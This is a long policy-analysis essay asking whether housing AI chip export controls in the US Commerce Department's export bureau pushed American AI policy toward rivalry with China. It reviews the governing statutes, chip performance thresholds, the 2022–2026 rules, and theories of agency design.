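# Did placing AI compute controls in a US export agency tilt AI policy toward rivalry with China?

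## The export agency and how it came to regulate computing power for AI

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, licenses exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 it began to require licenses for sending China the most advanced computer chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models. The power to grant or refuse those licenses has been the US government's strongest means of controlling AI ever since, although Congress never set BIS up to oversee AI. Did placing this power in an export agency tilt US AI policy toward rivalry with China?

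According to the tilt claim, control by an export agency moved US policy toward rivalry with China and away from safety. The argument is that officials who spend their days deciding which foreigners may have a technology will treat AI as an advantage to keep from a rival and neglect dangers that are the same no matter who builds it.

The necessity claim is that only an agency like BIS had the legal authority and data to regulate computing power for AI. On this view, the alternative in 2022 was to have no controls.

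Both claims could be true. BIS may have been the only body able to act and may still have tilted policy by using the methods it knew. Statutes and agency records can settle most of the necessity claim, but the tilt claim depends on a guess about what the same presidents would have done through another agency. In the tilt claim, "safety" means safety oversight, or government checks on whether an AI system is dangerous, whoever builds or uses it.

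### An agency for goods with two uses

Three departments divide control of American exports. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury runs sanctions against particular countries and people, and Commerce, through BIS, handles commercial goods that could also serve a military. The line between weapons and these commercial goods is blurry (a laptop processor can guide a missile), but a chip designed for commercial data centers falls under Commerce. Nobody had to pick BIS as a regulator of AI, because an older classification of goods had already given it authority over the chips, and the government only had to decide to use that authority.

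An Under Secretary of Commerce runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Two assistant secretaries serve under that official, one for export administration, which covers rules and licenses, and one for export enforcement. The bureau's mission statement combines national security, foreign policy and economic objectives, and ends with "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership".

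The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS guiding principles* rank its two duties. Security is the "paramount concern". The second duty is to avoid harming the competitiveness of American industry without an appreciable gain in security, so an exporter's lost sales count against a control only if it does not appreciably improve security. The principles mention the Office of Homeland Security, which became a department in 2003, so they were probably written around 2002 and without AI in mind. The tension between the two duties is older still. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), an overview for Congress, describes balancing security and export competitiveness as a problem that goes back several decades.

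BIS draws most of its export-control power from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. The Act's opening policy statement, now in Title 50 of the US Code, "War and National Defense," permits export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary for one of two purposes. The first is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. The second is to further American foreign policy significantly, or to meet declared international obligations. Congress added that national security requires the United States to lead in science, technology and manufacturing, and that officials must keep checking whether controls erode that leadership.

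Congress named no rival in the policy statement, which refers to "any other country or combination of countries", and this counts against the tilt claim. The purposes it listed give the claim some support, because they are mostly about what foreign recipients might do with American goods: build weapons of mass destruction, strengthen a hostile military, commit terrorism, or disrupt critical infrastructure. The last two overlap with a concern of AI safety, the misuse of a model by criminals or terrorists. None is plainly about an accident or loss of control involving a system that never leaves its American maker.

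The Act gives the President the power to control exports, and the Secretary of Commerce exercises it on the President's behalf. BIS writes and enforces the detailed requirements, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It has issued most of its chip rules as interim final rules, which can take effect before the public has a chance to comment.

Commerce doesn't act alone in any of this. Under ECRA the Secretary must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy when keeping the lists of controlled items and foreign recipients and when requiring licenses, as the U.S. Code sets out. For single applications the procedure comes from Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995. It works as follows:

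1. Commerce receives the application and refers it to the other three departments, any of which may review it.
2. Each reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial.
3. If they disagree, an interagency committee takes up the case, and its chair, a Commerce official, decides.
4. A department that objects can appeal to a more senior committee, which votes, then to a board of Cabinet members, and finally to the President.

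The Pentagon therefore has a say in whether a license to sell chips to China is granted, and a right to appeal the decision. Anyone who blames the outcome on the culture of a trade bureau, or credits BIS alone, has to account for the other departments' role in the decision.

### The legal tools

Six terms recur in everything that BIS has done about AI.

- An export license is the government's permission for a particular export. In April 2025 the government began to require one for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, as the law firm Steptoe (2025) noted.
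- The control list (in full, the Commerce Control List) is BIS's catalog of items that need a license for at least some destinations. Advanced AI chips are under entry 3A090.
- The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that need a license to receive American items, including many that other buyers can get freely. BIS announced 140 additions to it on one day in December 2024, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).
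- An end-use control makes the license depend on what the recipient will do with an item. Under section 744.24 of the EAR, for instance, a seller needs a license for advanced chips that it knows will go to a data center supplying a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
- An "is informed" letter imposes a license requirement on one named company at once, without public rulemaking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed one to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on June 12, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).
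- A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. If a Chinese citizen on a work visa in California reads controlled chip designs, the employer has exported them to China.

Destination matters for most of these, so BIS sorts countries into groups. The relevant group for AI is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

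Exports under the EAR include more than physical shipments. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the regulations have long applied to software, source code and the electronic transmission of non-public technical data. They also apply to some goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a license for an item from a foreign factory if the factory relied on certain American technology or equipment. Without that rule, the chip controls would have had an obvious gap, since most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan.

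### Why the controls fell on chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The term has no settled legal meaning, and officials have defined it in at least two ways. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, used the amount of computation in training. It required licenses for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an amount of computing that Steptoe estimated would cost about $70 million. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. An executive order of June 2, 2026 used ability instead, directing officials to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through classified tests of cyber skills, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*.

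The first of these lines helps show why chips became the point of control. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need about 3,200 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about four months if they ran at full speed throughout, which no real cluster does. A frontier developer therefore needs thousands of costly chips, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring or restricting those chips and data centers.

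A developer also needs data and algorithms, and both are much harder to control than chips. Anyone can copy a data set at almost no cost. Algorithms are even harder to control because an important advance may fit into a few lines of code, which, as Cremean observes, are easy to steal. Export licenses can't control open models once a developer has put the weights on the internet, because there is no shipment left to stop. Cremean also argues that closed models are only slightly better protected, since engineers can reverse-engineer them from open ones. Her evidence for this claim is thin, consisting of a trade-press article and a LinkedIn post, but the case for controlling chips doesn't depend on it.

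Chips differ on each of these points. A company cannot download a chip, and a large stock of chips is hard to hide because it takes up space and draws power. Officials can also set numerical thresholds for chips. BIS's main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Chips also have few suppliers, which is why Steptoe calls computing power a "chokepoint". Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and both depend on machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

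BIS came to control hardware partly by ruling out the alternatives. Cremean writes that the US government flagged AI early on as a high-risk emerging technology, yet in the years after 2018 it put very little AI software on the control list, and what it listed was narrow. She argues that officials held back because most software controls would not have worked. She infers this from what they did and quotes no official who gave that reason, but it fits how little software they listed.

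Chips are still not easy to control. Steptoe cites a 2023 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers could bring up to 12,500 chips a year into China, and adds that the true number may be far higher. Chinese companies have also bought chips through subsidiaries and third countries, and stockpiled them before new rules took effect. Cremean doubts that even well-run hardware controls do more than limited good.

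A company in Shanghai can also rent chips in a Malaysian data center and use them over the internet, which lawyers call remote access. BIS had advised for years that selling computing capacity this way was a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice. Because BIS's powers applied to exports, it could block a chip's shipment more easily than it could track how the chip was used afterwards.

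### The main steps, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took most of the steps below by changing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) gives the date of the first rule, and a later BIS notice gives the date of the 2023 update. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) covers the history of the AI Diffusion Rule. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) for "artificial intelligence", after an executive order changed the official vocabulary. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports the end of the Anthropic order, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the date the last rule took effect.

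- October 7, 2022: BIS releases its first rule on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 17, 2023: BIS updates and tightens the 2022 controls.
- September 2024: BIS proposes that developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters report to it.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforces.
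- January 2026: BIS moves some advanced chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- June 12, 2026: Commerce orders Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national uses its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models; it lifts the restrictions by June 30.
- November 19, 2026: BIS's rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

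## How an agency's home could shape AI policy

All the measures listed above went through the Commerce Department. This is consistent with the claim that placing the controls there tilted policy toward rivalry with China, but also with the view that the White House had already chosen rivalry and used whichever office could issue the orders. Testing the claim requires explaining how an agency's position in government could change a policy, and what would look different if it had not.

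Placing AI compute controls in an export agency could plausibly shape AI policy in three ways. Officials may describe AI in the terms of their existing mandate (the mission mechanism). An export license sorts recipients by destination and nationality, whichever agency issues it (the instrument mechanism). Work on chips for China may use up staff, attention and political effort that would otherwise go to safety oversight (the displacement mechanism).

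### The politics of agency design

The political scientist James Q. Wilson wrote in 1989 that "organization matters, even in government agencies." *Structuring Regulators*, a research review by Carrigan and Poole (2015), mostly supports his claim but concludes that structure never fully determines how a regulator performs.

Political choices and conflicts shape an agency's structure, which complicates any test of how that structure affects policy. *Agency Design and Political Control*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, describes as standard the view that Congress and the President keep a bureaucracy responsive by choosing its structure and procedures carefully. Terry Moe was more critical, writing in 1989 that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective" because its design comes out of fights between interest groups (quoted in Wikisum's notes on *The Politics of Bureaucratic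 Structure*). Zegart's *Flawed by Design* similarly argues that frequent elections, the separation of powers and political compromise handicapped the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council from the start.

If politicians design an agency to suit the policy they want, a match between its structure and its policy is weak evidence that the structure shaped the policy. BIS is a somewhat better test than most agencies because nobody gave it authority over chips with frontier AI in mind. But officials chose to use that authority in 2022, and they may have done so because it suited a policy they already had.

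David Lewis, another political scientist, studied insulation, the arrangements that shield an agency from presidential control, such as fixed terms and protection from dismissal. BIS has little insulation because its head is a presidential appointee inside a Cabinet department. Even a separate agency can be merged into a department. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* notes that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency became part of the State Department in 1999.

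### Mission: seeing AI through the mandate

An official has to justify a restriction to lawyers, superiors and other departments, and the safest justification uses the words of the statute. ECRA refers to foreign military potential and American leadership, and the U.S. Code directs the President to maintain that leadership when using export powers. In those terms, a model that deceives its own operators matters mainly if a foreign government might obtain it.

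The US Forest Service shows how an agency can make a habit of favoring one part of its mission. Congress charged it with protecting wildlife, soil and water as well as producing timber, but it traditionally put timber first. Carrigan and Poole explain that it did this by hiring suitable people, training them in a way that weeded out nonconformists, and moving rangers before they grew close to local communities. Equivalent evidence for BIS would show whom the bureau hires and promotes, and how those people talk about AI among themselves.

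An agency's formal mandate may matter less than how the agency sees itself. Sharon Gilad compared two financial regulators, Britain's Financial Services Authority and the Banking Supervision Department of the Bank of Israel. Both were responsible for limiting the risks banks took and protecting bank customers, and both came under press and political pressure to do more for customers. The Israeli department saw itself as a guardian of the banks' soundness and resisted. The British authority, which wanted above all to be a world-class innovator, enthusiastically took up customer protection and neglected bank risk, leaving Britain more exposed to the financial crisis than Israel.

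This comparison supports the idea that an agency's self-image steers its attention, but it fits BIS poorly in one respect. BIS had never been given a duty to oversee AI safety, so it had no such duty to neglect, as each of the bank regulators did. If safety lost out, the fault would lie with the government as a whole for not giving safety an equally strong home, and only indirectly with the bureau.

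The history of export controls is also evidence against a strict version of the mission mechanism. In the Export Administration Act of 1979 (*Public Law 96-72*), Congress set the same economic test for controls that it repeated in ECRA four decades later. In 1983, Commerce moved China into the most liberal group of export destinations, alongside Western Europe and Japan, according to Phenomenal World. The value of approved licenses for China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985. Some of that growth must reflect Chinese demand rather than leniency. Still, officials working under nearly the same statement of purpose treated China as a customer in one period and as a rival in another.

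### Instrument: what an export license can sort

Mario Daniels and John Krige wrote *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022), the first complete history of American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. They describe a license as covering a specific item, country and use in their reply to four reviewers in Epstein, Link and colleagues (2022), *Roundtable XXIV-8*. Their description does not include how carefully a developer tests its models.

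Suppose a cautious laboratory in Shanghai and a reckless one in California want the same ten thousand chips. The Shanghai laboratory's supplier must apply for a license and may not get it. The California laboratory's supplier needs no license because the chips stay in the country, so no licensing officer has a reason to look at the laboratory's safety tests. A research scholar at Yale Law School made the general point in *Export Control as National Security Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), writing that governments seek safety from such technology "not by restricting its harmful use but by restricting its users".

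That goes a little too far, because licenses can carry conditions about conduct, and some have been very intrusive. In the 1970s the United States required American monitors to be present where a Soviet institute at Serpukhov used high-performance computers, and it later required monitors for American satellites launched on Chinese rockets. *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), from CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, describes four approaches governments have taken to dangerous dual-use technology. One lets countries use a technology under agreed rules, with safeguards that make cheating easier to detect. BIS could in principle have made chip sales conditional on safety tests of the models the buyer trained, but this would bind foreign buyers and not most American developers.

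Licensing power may also discourage companies from reporting a danger, because telling BIS about a dangerous capability may give it a reason to restrict their sales. In its *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, CSER, a center at Cambridge University that studies catastrophic risks, recommended a forum where developers could raise security concerns "without fear of immediate export control restrictions".

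The bureau's culture matters less in the instrument mechanism than in the mission mechanism. If the Energy Department had issued the same licenses under the same Act, the licenses would still have sorted buyers by country.

### Displacement: what does not get done

An organization with several goals tends to work on the ones it can measure, especially when pay and promotion depend on results. Officials can count license decisions, additions to the Entity List and seized chips, but not the accidents that a safety test prevented. Carrigan and Poole give the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which has concentrated on approving new medicines and given less attention to those already on sale.

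Chip controls could displace AI safety work within BIS and, on a larger scale, across the government. A Commerce Secretary who spends the week on Nvidia's sales to China has less time for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body in the same department that tests AI models. Senators who have just passed a chip bill may feel that they have dealt with AI. But the controls may instead have helped safety work by bringing money to AI, along with officials who then took an interest in safety. Housing the two functions together can also help each by making it easier to share information. Showing displacement would therefore require evidence that people, funds or meetings moved from safety to chip controls, not just that safety work fell during a busy year for chips.

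The Minerals Management Service shows why this kind of detail matters. It collected the government's revenue from offshore oil and gas and also regulated the drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, many commentators concluded that the revenue work had corrupted the safety work, and the government broke the agency up. Christopher Carrigan's later research cast doubt on that conclusion. The two functions had separate staffs under separate associate directors, and only a few senior officials were involved in both. The fees the agency kept came from leases that were not yet producing, so delaying a company's permission to drill would have brought in more money. Before the spill, reformers had complained that the two functions were too separate.

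The parallel with BIS is loose, since the Minerals Management Service did have a safety duty. But the case still shows that a story about an agency's conflicted mission can be convincing and lead to a reorganization even if it is largely wrong.

### A White House that would have used any agency

The simplest alternative to the tilt claim is that presidents wanted rivalry with China and BIS followed their orders. Moe argued in 1985 that presidents since Franklin Roosevelt had increasingly moved policymaking into the White House and put loyal appointees into the departments, according to Wikisum. Appointees can quickly change what an agency does. In 1981 Ronald Reagan made Michael Connolly, who favored industry, general counsel of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which sues employers for discrimination. The number of lawsuits the commission filed fell almost at once, against the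 wishes of much of its staff, and rose just as abruptly when he left.

China's reclassification in 1983 also fits this explanation. Reagan wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and the groups into which Commerce sorted countries for export controls reflected his foreign policy.

Career officials are not always so compliant. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, built a public movement against adulterated food that led to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 and gave his department new powers. Also, if only BIS could act on computing power, as the necessity claim holds, no president could have used "any agency". The White House may have set the policy's aim while the tools available to BIS determined its form.

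### A statute with few permitted reasons

Because ECRA's purposes do not plainly cover an AI accident in the United States, any agency that used the Act would have had to justify its rules on national security or foreign policy grounds. The rules would then have read as part of a rivalry with China, whatever their drafters believed.

The reasons a law permits for export controls do seem to affect how officials use them. The law before ECRA also let presidents restrict exports of goods in short supply, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) notes. This economic ground mattered a great deal in the 1940s, when the Truman administration used export controls to keep steel and food at home and hold down prices. By Phenomenal World's account, a dispute over cottonseed oil and other edible fats, which Southern congressmen wanted to sell abroad, nearly kept the Export Control Act of 1949 from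 passing.

Foreign policy is a broad heading, however. In 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added surveillance systems to their control list because governments had used Western products against protesters in the Arab Spring. *Beyond Economics and Security* (Pryor, 2016) describes the US response. BIS asked for comments on its draft rule in 2015, and Google, Microsoft, Symantec and others objected that it would hamper computer security research. By March 2016 the government had said it would propose dropping the controls. An export agency can therefore address a harm that has little to do with military rivalry. It abandoned this attempt because the rule threatened useful work, which is a problem with export controls as a tool more than with the statute.

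### A trade department with reasons to go easy

Commerce serves exporters, so one might expect BIS to be soft on China. Advocates of tougher controls have thought so. In 1976 the Bucy Report, a Pentagon study led by a Texas Instruments executive, called for giving the Defense Department more authority over technology exports. In 1983 Senator Garn and 18 colleagues introduced a bill that, according to a Reagan Library document, would have moved export administration into a new independent Office of Strategic Trade and strengthened the security controls. After Loral, an American satellite maker, helped Chinese engineers investigate a failed rocket launch in 1996, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as munitions, which Commerce does not license.

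The bureau's own language was milder in those years. In a 1997 speech, the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, promised to keep sensitive goods from dangerous countries without unnecessary controls. *U.S. Export Controls Across Time* (Alter, 2025) reviews Hugo Meijer's history of export policy toward China, which describes a "Run Faster" coalition that wanted to stay ahead by innovating and "Control Hawks" who wanted to deny China technology. Meijer places the hawks mainly in Congress, with allies in think tanks and the Pentagon.

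If this is right, the tough chip rules came about despite their home in the Commerce Department. But an agency can favor exports and still encourage rivalry. Competition with Japan in the 1980s persuaded American officials that military power depended on winning commercial markets, a doctrine they called economic security. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (Krige and Daniels, 2023) quotes William Reinsch, a senior Commerce official, as saying in 1999 that "a second-class commercial satellite industry means a second-class military satellite industry." An official who held this view might want to sell China more chips and still think of AI as a race. Commerce's trade mission is therefore evidence against the idea that BIS made controls stricter, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it helped frame AI as a contest.

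### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Rule texts | Disputes between agencies | After a change of president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Present AI's dangers as foreign gains | Each agency argues from its own mandate | Framing lasts, because career staff stay |
| Instrument | Sort by country, buyer and chip; say little about developers' safety | Mostly about which buyers and chips | Limits move, but sorting by country stays |
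| Displacement | No clear prediction | Over staff, money and senior officials' time | Safety work recovers if chip work shrinks |
| White House | Follow the president's stated aims | The White House leads or overrules BIS | Policy moves with the president |
| Statute | Cite security and foreign policy whatever the motive | Over what the law permits | Legal grounds stay; policy moves within them |
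| Trade mission | Give weight to exporters' losses | Commerce wants looser rules than Defense | Controls loosen when outside pressure eases |

Rule texts are the least useful evidence for distinguishing the effects of mission, instrument and statute, because all three would produce pages about national security and China. A passage that made a point of covering or excluding safety would be more informative. Published documents also don't show the arguments behind them. Two of the reviewers in Epstein and colleagues made this complaint about Daniels and Krige's book, which relies largely on official reports and congressional hearings.

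Recorded disputes are better evidence. If Commerce pressed for looser rules and the White House refused, the mission mechanism becomes a much weaker explanation for why the controls were strict. Comparing countries is harder. Pryor tried to test whether a stronger role for the defense ministry reduces sensitive exports to China, and scored the ministry's involvement as 1 in Japan, 2 in Britain and 3 in the United States. Each country's score stayed the same throughout, so the test cannot separate the ministry's influence from other differences between the countries.

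When a new president takes office, the statute and most of the career staff stay the same, but the aims at the top change. If policy toward China then shifts sharply, the bureau's mission cannot have been dictating it. Sorting by country could continue even so, and so could neglect of safety, though the new president might have his own reasons for neglecting it.

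## What the export rules say they are for

Federal agencies explain their reasons for each rule in a preamble printed in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The preambles to the chip rules show which dangers BIS chose to mention and how often they were dangers that any AI developer could cause. They don't show whether BIS mentioned those dangers because of its own mission or because its statute required it to.

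The table covers three rules and one proposal. BIS wrote all of them under President Biden.

| Document | Harms named | Who is bound | Technical threshold | What an applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction, surveillance and other human rights abuses | Anyone sending the chips to China | Speed times bit length of 4,800, and data transfer of 600 gigabytes a second | Reasons strong enough to overcome a presumption of denial |
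| October 2023 update | The same, plus frontier models that improve weapons, military planning and cyberattacks | Anyone sending the chips to Macau or to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close partners | TPP of 4,800, or a lower TPP if the chip packs its power into a small area | For China and others in D:5, the same as in 2022; elsewhere BIS presumes approval for most buyers |
| January 2024 proposal | Theft of data, espionage, attacks on infrastructure, AI-assisted hacking | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | None fixed; the Commerce Secretary would set one | No license; providers check foreign customers' identities and report some AI training |
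| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance | Exporters to most of the world, with 18 allies largely exempt | Chips at the upper 2023 thresholds; weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Depends on the country; operators of large data centers must meet security standards |

### China's armed forces and police

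The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) based its case for the October 2022 rule on the Chinese government's use of advanced computers for faster military planning and logistics, autonomous systems for electronic warfare, and calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also noted China's announced intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. BIS declined to take public comment first on the part of the rule covering chipmaking equipment, citing the "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions."

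BIS also raised concerns about surveillance, writing that Chinese authorities were using AI to monitor and track citizens without regard for basic human rights. It told licensing officers to treat respect for human rights worldwide as an American interest. The rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations. Most were supercomputing centers, universities and chip designers, but they included SenseTime and Megvii, which make face-recognition systems. A ban on helping a government spy on its own people has little to do with winning an AI race, and it isn't safety oversight either, because BIS objected to one government's use of the technology rather than to a flaw in it.

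BIS did not mention the theft of model weights or a model escaping its operators' control in this preamble. It also did not discuss misuse by criminals or terrorists in general, although the new entries for chips also fell under older anti-terrorism controls on Iran, Syria and North Korea. These omissions are weak evidence of neglect, because the rule came out less than two months before ChatGPT, when few officials anywhere were writing about those dangers.

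Two exceptions in the rule limited the damage to American and allied companies, as one would expect from a trade department. BIS did not apply its new chip license requirement to deemed exports, so the requirement did not cover sharing technology with a Chinese engineer working in the United States. For chipmaking equipment, BIS said it would review applications case by case if the factory in China belonged to a company from the United States or a listed partner country, and presume denial for most others. BIS still estimated that the new chip controls would bring in 1,600 more license applications a year.

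### A chip just over the line

Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip released in 2020, shows how the 2022 threshold worked. BIS already used the calculation behind total processing performance (TPP), though not yet the name. Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was

312 × 16 = 4,992

which is 4% above the limit of 4,800. Using 8-bit numbers makes no difference, because the chip then runs twice as fast and the product is the same. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS counted only the speed for dense ones.

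Under the entry's second test, a chip needed a license only if it could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so slow connections leave much of the processing power idle. Nvidia lists the speed of the A100's main links as 600 gigabytes a second, so the chip met both tests. The company then made the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing speed and the same score of 4,992, but the entry didn't cover it because its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second.

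In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS had learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the covered ones. The update named the score TPP and dropped the data-transfer test. The document is confusing on this point because BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the test. But the new thresholds do not include it, and the National Law Review also reported that BIS had removed it.

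To stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones, BIS then added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. If a designer split the 826-square-millimeter A100 into two equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800. But each would still have a density of about 6.0, so each would need a license under the update, which covered any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

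Neither number depends on what the buyer does with the chip. An A100 scores 4,992 whether it goes to a hospital, a weapons laboratory or a company that never tests its models. In 2022, BIS had exporters calculate the score from the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so they didn't need to know anything about the customer. This makes the threshold easy to apply, but a licensing officer can't use it to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

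### Frontier models in the 2023 update

The update also comes close to a general warning about AI. BIS described "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" as particularly problematic because people could use them to design better weapons of mass destruction. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks, and a terrorist group could misuse one as easily as an army could. BIS did not develop this broader risk, and in the same paragraph it turned to China's goal of surpassing the United States and its allies in military power. Its list of the most worrying uses of frontier models was almost entirely military, including unmanned combat systems, target recognition and missile guidance, with cyberattacks at the end.

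In the document, BIS answered 43 public comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter supported the controls because unmonitored AI and supercomputers might "fall into the wrong hands" and threaten the whole world. BIS replied only, "BIS agrees." Another commenter asked for closer ties with China to lower the risk of war. BIS answered that the government was already working with China to reduce tensions, but would act where the Chinese Communist Party's policies conflicted with American interests.

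In other replies, BIS wrote more openly about staying ahead. A commenter quoted Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as saying that a lead of only a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible." BIS described the 2022 controls as consistent with Sullivan's policy. It also wrote that the most effective policy would both restrict China's access to key technologies and promote American and allied leadership. It denied that the controls were meant to protect American trade.

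BIS's reply about Sullivan supports the explanation that the White House set the aim and BIS carried it out, but does not prove it. BIS wrote the reply a year after the rule, and by then it had good reason to present its work as part of the president's strategy.

The update also extended the controls to several dozen more countries, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. BIS would presume approval for sales to most of these countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Saudi company in Riyadh could therefore expect a license for chips that BIS would probably refuse to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same city. For some less powerful chips, a seller shipping to China could notify BIS in advance instead of getting a license. BIS and the other departments then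 had 25 days to review the sale.

### Foreign customers in the cloud

In the 2023 update, BIS asked for ideas on checks that cloud companies could run on their customers. Three months later it proposed such checks in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal carried out a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and was not an export control under ECRA. The order rested on the president's emergency economic powers.

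The proposal would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explain. The companies would also have to report any transaction with a foreigner that could result in a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. BIS did not specify how large such a model must be, leaving the Commerce Secretary to set the technical conditions later. Morrison Foerster warns in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. The Secretary could also restrict or forbid service to customers from certain countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

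This document describes different dangers from those in the chip rules. JD Supra summarizes them as hackers who rent American servers to steal data, spy or attack critical infrastructure, and who might train AI models to automate that work. Such hackers could come from any foreign country and need not serve an army. The bureau had concentrated on China's military when it used ECRA, but it concentrated on cybercrime and espionage when it used an emergency order about hacking. That fits the statute explanation better than the mission explanation, since the bureau's mission had not changed in three months. But President Biden had also ordered Commerce to propose reporting requirements for AI training, so the bureau's staff did not choose the subject freely.

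Even here, BIS sorted people by nationality. An American customer could have trained the same model on the same servers without causing a report.

### Tiers, guarded data centers and model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before Biden left office. In its summary, the bureau gave the rule's aim as "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI." The White House warned at the same time that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance.

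The rule divided the world into three tiers, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes briefly:

- Eighteen allies, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions.
- About 120 other countries faced caps. Most could import a total TPP of 790 million from 2025 through 2027. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap came to roughly 50,000 of them. Poland, Switzerland, India and Saudi Arabia were all in this tier.
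- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under an arms embargo could not expect to get the chips at all.

A buyer in the middle tier could get around its country's cap by becoming a validated end user, a company that BIS had approved in advance. It had to protect its data centers against intruders and hackers, screen its staff and report regularly to BIS. An American cloud company with the broadest approval also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year by a university or company did not count against the national cap.

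BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. A developer would need a license to send the weights of its most powerful closed models to most countries, but companies from the United States and the 18 allies could store them abroad if they met security conditions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* treats the security requirements as one of the rule's three main parts, alongside the controls on chips and weights.

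The protection of model weights has the best claim of anything in the four documents to be a safety measure. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or any outside monitoring. Good locks and careful staff make that theft harder for a criminal gang as well as for Chinese intelligence. An official worried only about accidents and terrorism would have had reason to want these conditions.

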